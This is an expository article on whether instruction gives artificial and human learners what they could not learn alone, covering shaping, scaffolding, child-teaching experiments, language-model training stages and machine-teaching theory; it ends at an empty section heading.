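# Teaching and shaping artificial agents: can instruction give a learner what it could not learn alone?

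## What is the difference between being taught and learning alone?

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moves in a game, motor commands for a robot or the next word of an answer. It can learn a task alone, from its own attempts and their outcomes, or with help from a teacher, which may be a person, a program or another agent. The help ranges from a well-chosen exercise to a full explanation. It is an open question whether such help only saves the learner time or supplies knowledge that the learner would never have reached by itself.

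### Turing's child machine

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing (1950) gave a practical reason for wanting a machine that people could teach. He thought a program able to pass for a human in conversation would probably need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. But he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that pace sixty people would need fifty years to write a billion. He proposed that programmers instead write a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind, and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education, and other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple, like a new notebook with mostly blank pages. Experimenters could build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better design.

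Turing thought that rewards and punishments could form part of a machine's education. He described a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He had built one and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. For example, a child who had to learn "Casabianca", a poem schoolchildren used to memorize, only by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows.

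A pupil who knows no English and must work out the poem's first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", from yes-or-no answers needs about 157 of them. The line has 33 characters, including spaces, each picked from 27 possibilities, and each answer carries at most one bit. A teacher who can speak can say the line in two seconds. Turing therefore wanted what he called "unemotional" channels beside the rewards. The teacher would use rewards to train the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, then do most of the teaching in that language. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the pupil but to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

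### Shaping, scaffolding and the zone of proximal development

In the same period the American psychologist B. F. Skinner showed how much a trainer can teach with rewards alone by choosing well what to reward. To teach a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its box, he first gave it food for turning slightly towards the spot. He then gave food only for moving towards it, then for standing closer and closer, then for bringing its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. This took two or three minutes with a bird already used to the food tray. A trainer who gave no food until the first complete peck might wait hours, days or weeks.

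Skinner's name for this was shaping: training a behaviour by rewarding successively closer approximations to it. He made a strong claim for it. The final response has a very low probability at the start, in some cases zero, and shaping can build complicated behaviour that the animal would otherwise never show. (Computer scientists later borrowed the word for reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to a task to guide an artificial learner towards the goal.)

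The pigeon example does not fully support the claim, as Skinner partly admitted. An adult pigeon already pecks, and will do so once its head is near the spot, so the trainer created only the habit of pecking there. Two of Skinner's students, Marian and Keller Breland, later found that an animal's existing habits can also interfere with training. They tried to train a pig and a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for food. The pig rooted its coin into the ground. The raccoon could manage one coin, but when given two, it rubbed them together as if washing food.

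Psychologists who study children usually have richer kinds of help in mind. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, a recent translation of work done before his death in 1934, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (2017) imagined two children who, working alone, both test at a mental age of seven. Given leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets only to seven and a half. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and what it can do with guidance the zone of proximal development ("proximate" in this translation). He argued that good teaching aims at this zone and so runs ahead of development. But he also wrote that a child can imitate actions beyond its own capacities only up to a limit.

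Scaffolding is the help that suits this zone: temporary support that lets a learner do what it cannot yet do alone, and that the teacher withdraws as the learner improves. Many people credit the word to Vygotsky. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, points out that he never used it, and traces the first extended treatment to a 1976 paper by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross on adults who helped small children build a block tower. They listed six things that a tutor does:

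- getting the child interested
- cutting down the number of choices
- keeping the child on the goal
- pointing out what matters
- containing frustration
- demonstrating a solution

They judged scaffolding by whether the child understood the task better and needed less help the next time, not by whether the tower was finished. They also thought the child had to recognise a solution before it could produce one. Scaffolding is therefore demanding for the tutor. In *From Tool to Teacher*, a paper on search engines that might teach their users, Elsweiler (2026) notes that scaffolding depends on reading the learner's needs accurately and that badly timed or excessive help can hinder the learner's independence.

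### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the standard formal version of learning from one's own attempts. *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020), a survey of methods by which one agent helps another, describes it in the usual way. At each moment the agent is in a state *s* and chooses an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number *r*, the reward. The agent's policy, π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At the start the agent doesn't know how the environment will respond or which actions bring reward, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

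Exploration works poorly when the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only on full success. For example, suppose a door opens only after one particular sequence of twenty presses on a four-button keypad. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. An agent that tries one at random every second will need about 35,000 years on average, and each failure rules out only one sequence.

### The stages of language-model training

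A language model has a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in stages that involve different amounts of teaching.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as adjusting the model to maximise the sum of log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used 7.1 trillion tokens for this stage of a fairly small model, and about 100 billion more for a second stage weighted towards science and reasoning. Hardly anyone wrote that text to educate a machine, so most of pre-training resembles Turing's "other experience" more than schooling. But the text does include textbooks, worked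 solutions and explanations that people wrote for one another, so a language model that later practises "alone" has already learned from human teaching.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as training on demonstrations or good examples of instructions and responses. The mathematics is almost the same, since the model still learns to predict the next token, but the tokens now belong to an answer that somebody chose for it to imitate.

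In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, it comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number or running code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose RLVR because every problem in their training set could be checked unambiguously, so they did not need a learned reward model, whose errors could overwhelm the reward signal. RLVR is the closest language-model training comes to learning alone, although people still choose the problems and write the checker.

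Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and distilled them all into one student. The distillation was on-policy, meaning that the student learned from text it wrote itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how close this comes to reinforcement learning in practice. In both, the same infrastructure collects the model's attempts. Reinforcement learning then scores them with a reward, while in on-policy distillation a teacher model annotates them.

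Developers also repeat and mix these stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes how the makers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 began with a small set of curated demonstrations, then used large-scale reinforcement learning. Next they fine-tuned the model on its own best answers, so some of the demonstrations came from the learner itself, and they finished with more reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell from the finished model alone which stage gave it a particular skill, so releases like that of Liu and colleagues, who published the weights from every major stage, are useful for research.

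To measure what a model can do at any stage, researchers often let it try a problem several times. The quantity pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 0.02, then pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is about 18% and pass@100 is about 87%. The model is the same in all three cases, and it can produce the solution but seldom does. Researchers call the probability that a model already gives to correct solutions its coverage. Practice with a sparse reward depends on coverage, since a model that never succeeds has no success to learn from. Pass@k can be misleading when answers are easy to guess, since blind guessing on a four-option quiz reaches a pass@10 of 94%.

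### The kinds of help

A teacher can give the learner a little information or a lot. The table lists the main kinds of help, from least to most informative, with the keypad as the example.

| Kind of help | What the teacher supplies | On the keypad |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Practice problems in a useful order | A door that opens on the first press of the code, then one that needs the first two, and so on |
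| Reward | A judgement on what the learner has just done | A light that comes on after each correct press |
| Hint or action advice | Part of the answer, or the next step | "No button comes twice in a row", or "press the third button now" |
| Demonstration | A complete correct performance | The teacher enters the code while the learner watches |
| Explanation | The reason why the performance is correct | The rule by which the owner picks a new code each day |

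The order is rough, and how much a teacher tells is a poor guide to how useful the help is. The hint that no button comes twice in a row cuts the 1.1 trillion sequences to 4.6 billion, still far too many to try by hand. The graded series of doors cuts the search to about fifty guesses on average, even though the teacher never names a button. A demonstration ends the search at once, but only for today's code. The explanation lets the learner open the door tomorrow as well, if the learner can follow it.

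Da Silva and colleagues define instruction more narrowly, as information that a teacher communicates to a learner in order to speed up learning. The information must be specific to the task, the learner must be able to interpret and absorb it, it must arrive during training, and the teacher must devise it without detailed knowledge of the learner's internal workings. Demonstrations, action advice and numerical feedback on the learner's current behaviour all qualify. Extra rewards that a designer builds in before training starts do not, and neither does copying one robot's memory into another. The teacher may be a human or a program, and need not always be better than the learner.

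These conditions suit the survey's subject, two agents that have to communicate across a gap, but they leave out some of what people ordinarily call teaching, such as a syllabus fixed in advance. The word "accelerating" matters more, because it makes speed the purpose of instruction and leaves out the possibility that the learner would never have succeeded alone.

### Three senses of "could not learn alone"

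People who say that a learner could not have learned something without a teacher may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who say a learner could not learn something alone may mean that the information is not in its environment. Vygotsky gives the example of a child who has every natural instinct for speech but never learns to speak because they grow up without hearing any. A pupil shut in a room with the title of the poem "Casabianca", but no book or teacher, is in the same position. The pupil could recite guesses forever, but nothing in the room would show which were right.

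They may mean that the information is there but would take too long to find. With the keypad, the right code opens the door, but a learner would need about 35,000 years to find it. Language models have the same difficulty with long answers. In principle, a model gives every possible text some probability above zero. But if a proof needs a thousand tokens in one exact order, and the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, a single attempt succeeds less than once in 10⁴⁵. Real proofs can be worded in many ways, which helps, though often not enough. Skinner's zero probability is the limiting case, in which the trainer would reward the behaviour but the animal never produces it.

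People who say a learner needed a teacher may mean only that it would have learned more slowly alone. Skinner's pigeon would probably have pecked the spot within some weeks and found the food without being taught. Most of the benefit that Da Silva and colleagues report is in speed, with agents that have a competent teacher learning tasks significantly faster than agents without one.

Whether a search is slow or infeasible depends on the resources available to the learner. A thousand agents working on a thousand keypads would cut a 35,000-year search to 35 years. But no number of extra attempts will supply missing information. An experimenter who stops the unaided learner after a thousand failures cannot yet tell whether the search was slow, the search was infeasible, or information was missing. To find out, the experimenter has to check whether the environment would have rewarded a correct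 attempt, and then estimate how many attempts the learner would have needed to make one.

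## What does teaching do for children, and what does it cost them?

Experiments that compare taught children with children left to work alone show that teaching helps many more children master a chosen skill, but can also make them less likely to discover things the teacher left out. There is less evidence for the popular belief that a tutor should adjust each piece of help to the child's last success or failure.

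### Tutoring with wooden blocks

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced scaffolding in a 1976 study of a tutor working with 30 children aged three to five. Each child had to build a pyramid from wooden blocks that fit together only in certain ways. The task can be done in 15 steps, and with help the children took 40 on average. *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents* (Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2021) describes the study as a model for teaching machines.

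The children first played with the blocks on their own. The tutor then got them interested in building the pyramid. When a child needed help, she could hand over a block, or join or separate a pair while the child watched. She also gave spoken help, asking a child who had made a mistake to compare two constructions and a child who had done something right to do more of the same.

Younger children needed much more of this help. According to Coggle's *child psychology topic 4*, a set of student notes on the study, the five-year-olds made more than 75% of the required joins without help, the four-year-olds 50% and the three-year-olds 10%. The three-year-olds often rejected the tutor's suggestions, especially spoken ones, but the older children almost never did. Showing worked better than telling at every age. With three-year-olds, showing succeeded 40% of the time and telling 18%. With five-year-olds,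 showing succeeded 80% of the time and telling 57%.

The children imitated only actions that they could already perform fairly well, and Wood, Bruner and Ross saw no child repeat the tutor's movements without understanding the goal. Often the tutor demonstrated a cleaner version of something a child had tried, which the child then imitated. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that such a demonstration mostly shows the child what to aim for next rather than how to move. Even children too young to build the pyramid could partly recognise a solution, since they took correct pairs apart less often than incorrect ones.

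Every child in the study had the same tutor, so the study cannot show how well they would have done alone or with a different kind of help. In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the rule that tutors should take more control after a child fails and less after the child succeeds. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the experiment had 32 children in four groups of eight. One group had tutors who followed the rule. The other groups had tutors who only demonstrated, only gave spoken instructions, or swung between the most and the least help. The children taught by the rule did better than the other groups by 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a teaching method.

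Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, in *What it takes to tutor* (2025), repeated the experiment with 285 children, several trained tutors and a preregistered analysis plan. The children taught by the rule did no better than the others. Hendrick reports that the tutors followed the rule about as faithfully as in 1978, and that the three comparison groups performed much as they had then. Only the original group of eight stood out. Those children had made far more attempts than the children in the replication, and may have been unusually keen. Smit suspects that many children this young could not attend to a shared task long enough to benefit.

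All four groups in both experiments had a teacher, so the results don't show how much the children gained from having help at all. The failed replication is evidence only against one rule for adjusting that help.

### Direct instruction and discovery

In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004), Klahr and Nigam compared children who had a teacher with children who had none. The children were learning to design a fair experiment by changing one thing at a time. The 112 children, most aged eight to ten, had two ramps and could vary the steepness, surface and length of each, and the type of ball. To find out whether steepness matters, a child should make one ramp steep and the other shallow and keep everything else the same.

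Klahr and Nigam first asked each child to design four experiments. Eight children got all four right and were already experts. In the direct-instruction group, the experimenter set up good and bad experiments, asked the children whether each one would let them "tell for sure" what made the difference, and explained the answer. The discovery group kept designing their own experiments with no examples, explanations or feedback. Afterwards, all the children designed four more.

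Excluding the experts, the taught children improved from 1.0 to 3.1 fair experiments out of four, and the discovery group improved from 0.6 to 1.5. Klahr and Nigam defined mastery as getting at least three right. By that standard, 40 of the 52 taught children (77%) mastered the skill, compared with 12 of the 52 who worked alone (23%). Among children who started with a score of zero or one, 69% of those taught and 15% of those who worked alone reached mastery.

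The children could see from the ramps how far a ball rolled, but not whether the comparison was fair. Twelve worked out the principle anyway, so a teacher was not strictly necessary. The experiment cannot show how many of the other 40 would have managed it with another week or year. The children had also had several years of school, so they were learning alone only in a limited sense.

Klahr and Nigam also tested whether children understand more deeply what they find out for themselves, as supporters of discovery learning often argue. About a week later, they brought the children back to criticise two science-fair posters, one about whether the number of holes in a Ping-Pong ball affects how far it flies and the other about whether boys or girls have better memories. Children who had mastered the skill through teaching made 12.5 valid criticisms on average, and those who had discovered it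 made 13.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Children who had not mastered it averaged 8.2 if they had been taught and 9.1 if they had been left to discover it. Klahr and Nigam concluded that what children learn matters more than how they learn it.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Only 12 children had discovered the method, too few to rule out a modest advantage, and they may have been the most able children in their group. The fairest comparison is between everyone assigned to teaching and everyone assigned to discovery, again without the experts. Based on the published averages, the taught children made about 11.5 criticisms each and the others about 10.2, or 7.0 and 6.6 without the comments about controlling variables. Teaching more than tripled the number of masters but made only a small difference to how well the children judged other people's research.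 Much of the gap between masters and non-masters probably exists because the masters were already better at this kind of reasoning.

Kuhn and Dean (2005) objected that a child who uses a strategy when told to may drop it after the lesson, and that Klahr and Nigam had not reported whether their pupils kept using it. But in Klahr's earlier work with Zhe Chen, taught children still did better than untaught ones on a test of experimental design seven months later. Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, followed children of the same age over a longer period and concluded that direct instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting mastery.

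Klahr and Nigam deliberately compared two extremes, and few teachers would leave a class with no questions or feedback. In 2011 Louis Alfieri and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies, that separated unassisted discovery from assisted discovery. Learners generally did worse with unassisted discovery than with explicit instruction. In assisted discovery, learners work things out with feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain their reasoning, and this generally worked better than other forms of instruction. The most effective methods in that analysis combined teaching with discovery, so the two are only partly in competition.

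### Why a teacher's silence is evidence

Teaching can also discourage learners from looking further. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), built a toy from coloured plastic pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button inside a blue tube turned on a light, a small pad played musical notes, and a pair of black tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

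They gave the toy to 85 children aged four to six at a science museum, in one of four ways:

- **Taught:** the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice.
- **Interrupted:** she did the same, then said that she had to stop and go and write something down.
- **Accidental:** she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and did it again.
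- **Baseline:** she only looked at the toy with the child.

She then told every child to play and try to figure out how the toy worked.

| Group | Time spent playing | Different kinds of action | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 seconds | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 seconds | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 133 seconds | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
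| Baseline | 206 seconds | 6.15 | not measured | 1.15 |

The taught children played for less time, tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. Shorter play does not fully explain these differences. The children who saw the accident played only 14 seconds longer on average but found far more of the other functions, and the taught children tried fewer actions than any other group even in the first minute.

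Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children were reasoning sensibly. By Bayes' rule, a learner's belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing evidence *d* should be proportional to P(*d*|*h*), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, times P(*h*), how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand. When a teacher chooses the evidence, P(*d*|*h*) depends on what a helpful person would show if *h* were true.

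Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does something besides squeak. A teacher who knows the toy and wants to help would probably show any other function, leaving it out, say, one time in ten. If she shows only the squeak, the child should lower the chance of another function from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. An accidental squeak is equally likely whether or not the toy does anything else, so the chance should stay at 50%. The interruption has an effect similar to the accident's, because the teacher might have been about to show more.

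A second experiment tested this explanation with 64 children, some of whom only overheard the lesson. Those who heard the experimenter teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who heard her teach their own parent found 1.31. A child can expect a lesson for another child to cover what they need to know, but a lesson for an adult may leave things out. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, though they learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

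Teaching had a real but modest drawback in the first experiment. Counting the squeak they had been taught, the taught children knew about 1.7 of the four functions, against 2.3 in the interrupted group. The baseline children knew 1.15 of the other three, plus the squeak if they had found it, so they may have known no more in total than the taught children. The experimenter also caused the problem by pretending that the squeak was the only function. A teacher who showed all four would have left little to discover. But no teacher can show what nobody knows yet, and Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore before the lesson.

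### What a learner could reinvent

Children might eventually have found every function of that toy alone, but they could not have reinvented their native language or the periodic table. In 2009 Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello distinguished these cases using the idea of a zone of latent solutions, which contains every behaviour that members of a species could invent individually, given the right materials and a reason to try. Seeing another animal use a stick may prompt an ape to pick one up, but if the behaviour is in the zone, the ape can work out the rest without copying. Tennie and colleagues argued that the traditions of great apes mostly lie inside this zone. Much of human culture lies outside it, because each generation has added to what it copied from the last.

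This differs from Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which covers what a child can do now with help. A child may need help today with something they would work out alone next year, so success with a tutor does not show that an individual could never invent the skill alone.

To test whether a behaviour is a latent solution, researchers give the materials to individuals who have never seen it done. If one of them invents the behaviour, it is a latent solution for that species. If none does, it may still be one, because the researchers may have tested too few individuals or not waited long enough.

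The dispute over the idea depends on how to interpret such failures. Some wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. When Kathelijne Koops and colleagues (2022) left nuts and stones for chimpanzees in Guinea that do not crack nuts, none of them started. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group to solve it, some of the others learned to solve it too. Critics take results like these as evidence that apes can also acquire skills they could not invent. Defenders can reply that three months in one sanctuary is a small sample of what a whole species might invent. Still, the puzzle-box experiment is a good model for testing whether a learner needs a teacher, because the chimpanzees had a long time to try alone before they received any help.

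### Machines taught like children

Several groups have built artificial versions of these situations. In *Informational Trade-offs of Learning from Expert Demonstration*, Gelpi, Tang and Cunningham used reinforcement learning to train a simulated agent, a neural network, to survive in a small grid world with two edible bushes and a wolf that sometimes hunted it. The agent trained on 200,000 games. In different versions, 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of these were recordings of an expert player, and the rest were the agent's own attempts.

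The agent did best when 25% of the games it learned from were the expert's, and every mixture of expert games and its own beat either kind alone. The agent that learned only from its own games did worst and never caught up within its 200,000 games, though the experiment cannot show whether it would have with more. The agent that learned only from the expert became very good at avoiding the wolf, but it stopped improving early because it never learned to eat reliably and starved.

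Gelpi and colleagues compare this result to what Bonawitz and colleagues call the double-edged sword of teaching, but the cause is probably different. The children explored less because of what they inferred from the teacher's omissions, whereas the simulated agent inferred nothing about the expert and could not explore when all its games were recordings. Experts rarely make beginners' mistakes, so recordings of their games rarely show how to recover from them.

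Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tried to imitate how parents talk with small children. A BabyLM is a small language model trained on about as much language as a child might encounter, here 100 million words. Such models can write mostly grammatical sentences but are bad at conversation. When Salhan and colleagues asked one what it liked to do in summer, it output "What's the matter?" followed by an unrelated argument.

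In Salhan and colleagues' method, a small model continues a telephone conversation and a much larger model rewrites its reply to make it more coherent and less repetitive. The small model is then trained to prefer the rewritten version to its own. This made its replies more grammatical and better connected. Adapting the larger model's language to the small model's level, as parents do with children, brought only limited further gains. Smit and colleagues similarly found no benefit when tutors adjusted their help to a child's last success or failure, but a result from one small model is weak evidence for a general rule. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words benefited little, if at all, from the method and often repeated themselves or became incoherent.

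Patania, Annese and colleagues, in *Teaching LLMs Naturally* (2026), compared ten teaching styles by having one copy of the language model GPT-4o teach another. The researchers invented ten alien species, each with a diet, a habitat, a body form, a way of moving and a social structure, for a total of 50 facts. Only the teacher had the full list. The teacher and learner took 20 turns each, and the learner then tried to write out the whole list.

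When the teacher explained from general categories down to examples, the learner recovered 49.4 of the 50 facts on average. When the teacher explained a part and then invited questions about it, the learner recovered all 50. It recovered only 22.6 when it had to ask all the questions itself, and 0.2 when the teacher began with examples and left it to infer the categories. The score correlated strongly (0.89) with the number of facts that came up in a conversation, so much of the difference between styles may be due to how many facts the teacher stated.

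The results also varied a lot between conversations. Patania and colleagues held only one conversation in each style for this comparison. When they repeated four styles on three sets of species, the examples-first style rose from 0.2 to 20.9 facts, while explanation from general categories stayed high at 46.5.

Patania and colleagues say that guided conversation works better than giving the learner a text to read, which yielded 19 facts. But two of their ten conversation styles scored lower than the text. The learner may also have learned more from the text than its score reflects. It reproduced 17 of the 26 different values but matched only two of the five category names, so it may have put facts it knew under the wrong heading. Recovering more facts did not help the learner play Twenty Questions about the species, as the correlation between the two scores was close to zero.

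The learner in this experiment needed a source of information, because it could not work out an invented alien's diet by reasoning alone. But a written list could supply that information as well as a teacher. The conversations also left the model's weights unchanged, so nothing from them would carry over to a new conversation unless someone supplied the text again.

### Where the comparison with children fails

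Children have goals of their own, and much of a tutor's work is getting them to adopt another. Three of the six tutoring functions that Wood, Bruner and Ross listed serve this purpose: gaining the child's interest, keeping the child on the goal and containing frustration. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no competing interests, because its designer sets the reward. Sigaud and colleagues want to build "teachable autonomous agents", which, like children, choose and pursue their own goals but can also take up goals that a person suggests. They describe two early examples, IMAGINE and DECSTR, which respond to language but still lack much of what they would need to learn from ordinary people.

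Children and machines also use demonstrations differently. In the block study, Wood, Bruner and Ross never saw blind copying. The children copied only what they could nearly do already, and only when they understood what it was for. Supervised fine-tuning is closer to blind copying, because it pushes a language model towards the demonstrated answer, token by token, whether or not the model could have come close to it alone.

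The preschooler also needed far less experience than the simulated agent. Two quick demonstrations taught the child the squeak, while the agent needed many thousands of games to learn to eat from a bush. In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) argue that infants learn from so little because they are curious, act on the world with their bodies and have responsive carers, and that current AI largely lacks these advantages. A teaching method that saves a child a little time might therefore save a machine much more, or might not work on it at all.

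One advantage of studying machines is that a researcher can copy an artificial learner, teach one copy and leave the other to practise alone for as long as the computing budget allows. Researchers can't teach a child a skill and then test whether the same child could have learned it alone, so Klahr and Nigam had to compare different children and allow for differences in ability.

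## How much faster can a taught learner be?

Researchers can use mathematical models to compare taught and untaught learners exactly. They specify the task, the learner and the teacher, then count the examples or attempts each learner needs. In some tasks a teacher barely reduces that number, but in others the untaught learner needs exponentially more.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose a learner has to find a metal's melting point to within 0.001 on a temperature scale from 0 to 1. Each example is a temperature labelled "solid" or "melted". *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through the mathematics of finding such a threshold for three kinds of learner.

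A learner that gets examples at random temperatures needs on the order of 1,000 of them. The melting point must lie between the hottest solid example and the coolest melted one, and the other 998 examples don't narrow the range further. A thousand random temperatures lie about 0.001 apart on average, so this range is likely to be small. If the learner guesses its midpoint, the guess is within 0.001 of the melting point about 86% of the time.

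A learner that can choose which temperatures to test needs only about 10 tests. It tests 0.5 first. If the metal melts, the melting point is no higher than 0.5, so the learner tests 0.25 next. Each test halves the interval that could contain the melting point, so ten tests shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original width.

A teacher who knows that the metal melts at 0.3 needs only two examples, "solid" at 0.2995 and "melted" at 0.3005, because any threshold that fits both is close enough. Two examples are also enough for any other accuracy. Without the teacher, the learner would need about a million random examples or 20 tests of its own to find the melting point to within a millionth.

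The learner can make most of the saving at 0.001 without a teacher. Choosing its own tests cuts its work by a factor of 100, and a teacher cuts it by a further factor of five. The learner still needs accurate answers to its questions, but it can get them by running tests with a furnace.

Counting examples also understates how much information the teacher supplies. Each test the learner runs on its own yields at most one bit, like a yes-or-no answer in Turing's poem example. When the teacher picks the temperature, the choice of number also carries information, which is why two of the teacher's examples can replace ten of the learner's tests.

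### The teaching dimension

The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to single out the right rule. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates it with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Each of the eleven possible rules has a threshold θ, from 1 to 11, and labels every number below θ "no" and the rest "yes". The learner keeps a list of the rules that fit the examples so far.

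To teach rule 9, the teacher shows that 8 is "no" and 9 is "yes", which leaves one rule on the list. Rule 11 takes a single example, that 10 is "no". In general, for a rule *h* in a class of rules *H*,

TD(*h*) = the size of the smallest set of examples that *h* fits and no other rule in *H* fits.

The teaching dimension of the whole class is that of its hardest rule, which here is 2.

The number of random examples a learner needs depends on a different quantity, the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). This is the size of the largest set of items that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can label any single number "yes" or "no", but no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

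The VC dimension can be much larger than the teaching dimension. If each example consists of 1,000 measurements and the rule is a flat boundary through that 1,000-dimensional space, the VC dimension is 1,001. Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples are enough to teach the boundary to a support vector machine, an algorithm that places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples on each side. The teacher puts one example on each side, so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle.

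The teaching dimension can also be larger than the VC dimension. Suppose at most one of 100 keys opens a door. The VC dimension is 1, since no rule allows two keys to work. But if none of the keys works, the teacher has to try all 100 in front of the learner to prove it. Zhu and colleagues note that either dimension can exceed the other by any amount.

A learner that expects help can learn about the keys from fewer examples. If it assumes that no key works unless the teacher shows one that does, the teacher can teach "none of them works" by showing nothing, and any other rule with one example. The preschoolers in Bonawitz and colleagues' toy experiment drew a similar conclusion from what their teacher left out. Preference-based teaching is the mathematical version of this idea. The teacher and learner agree on a ranking of the rules, and the teacher only has to eliminate those ranked above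 the right one. If lower thresholds rank first, one example showing that 8 is "no" teaches rule 9.

### Collusion

Agreements between teacher and learner can also make the theory trivial. The two could number all the rules and items, and agree that showing item 9 means "the answer is rule 9", whatever the item's label. The teacher could then convey any rule with one example, but the learner would be reading a code instead of learning from examples.

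Theorists therefore forbid collusion, although Zhu and colleagues say there is no generally accepted definition of it. In 1996 Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed requiring the learner to reach the right rule even when someone adds more correct examples to the teacher's set. The two melting examples pass this test because further correct examples can only narrow the gap between them. The numbering code fails because the learner cannot tell which example is the message once others are added.

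Preference-based teaching is collusion-free even by the strictest definition that Zhu and colleagues found. But a ban on collusion also excludes the most ordinary kind of teaching, telling the pupil "the answer is nine", because language is a code that teacher and pupil agreed on beforehand. The teaching dimension measures how much a teacher can achieve with well-chosen examples alone.

### What the teacher has to know about the student

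The best examples for one learner may mislead another. Suppose a teacher wants to teach a line through the origin with a slope of 1. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, which finds the line closest to the data, the single point (1, 1) is enough. But a learner that uses ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes, computes the slope from a point (*x*, *y*) as *xy* / (*x*² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ = 1, this learner gets a slope of 1/2 from the same point.

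The teacher can correct for this by showing the false point (1, 2), which gives exactly 1 if the penalty is 1, but 2/3 if the penalty is 2. An honest teacher could show (10, 10) instead, which gives 0.99 with a penalty of 1 and 0.98 with a penalty of 2. The honest lesson never gives exactly 1, but its result depends much less on whether the teacher guesses the penalty correctly.

Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who is unsure of the penalty can test the learner, by asking it to predict a new point and working backwards from the answer. A teacher with a whole class of different learners generally can't find one set of examples that is perfect for all of them. Even with full knowledge of a single learner, choosing the smallest set can be computationally intractable. (An attacker who plants misleading data in a training set faces much the same problem.)

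Most people who teach a machine do not know its algorithm. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) asked 800 people to teach a simple algorithm the coloured regions of a map by picking pixels as examples. They could see its current guess but got no explanation of how the algorithm worked. Eight well-chosen pixels were enough to teach any of the maps perfectly. In preliminary trials, even the simplest algorithms were hard at first for people unfamiliar with machine learning, and more complex ones needed substantially more examples.

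### Learners that choose their own questions

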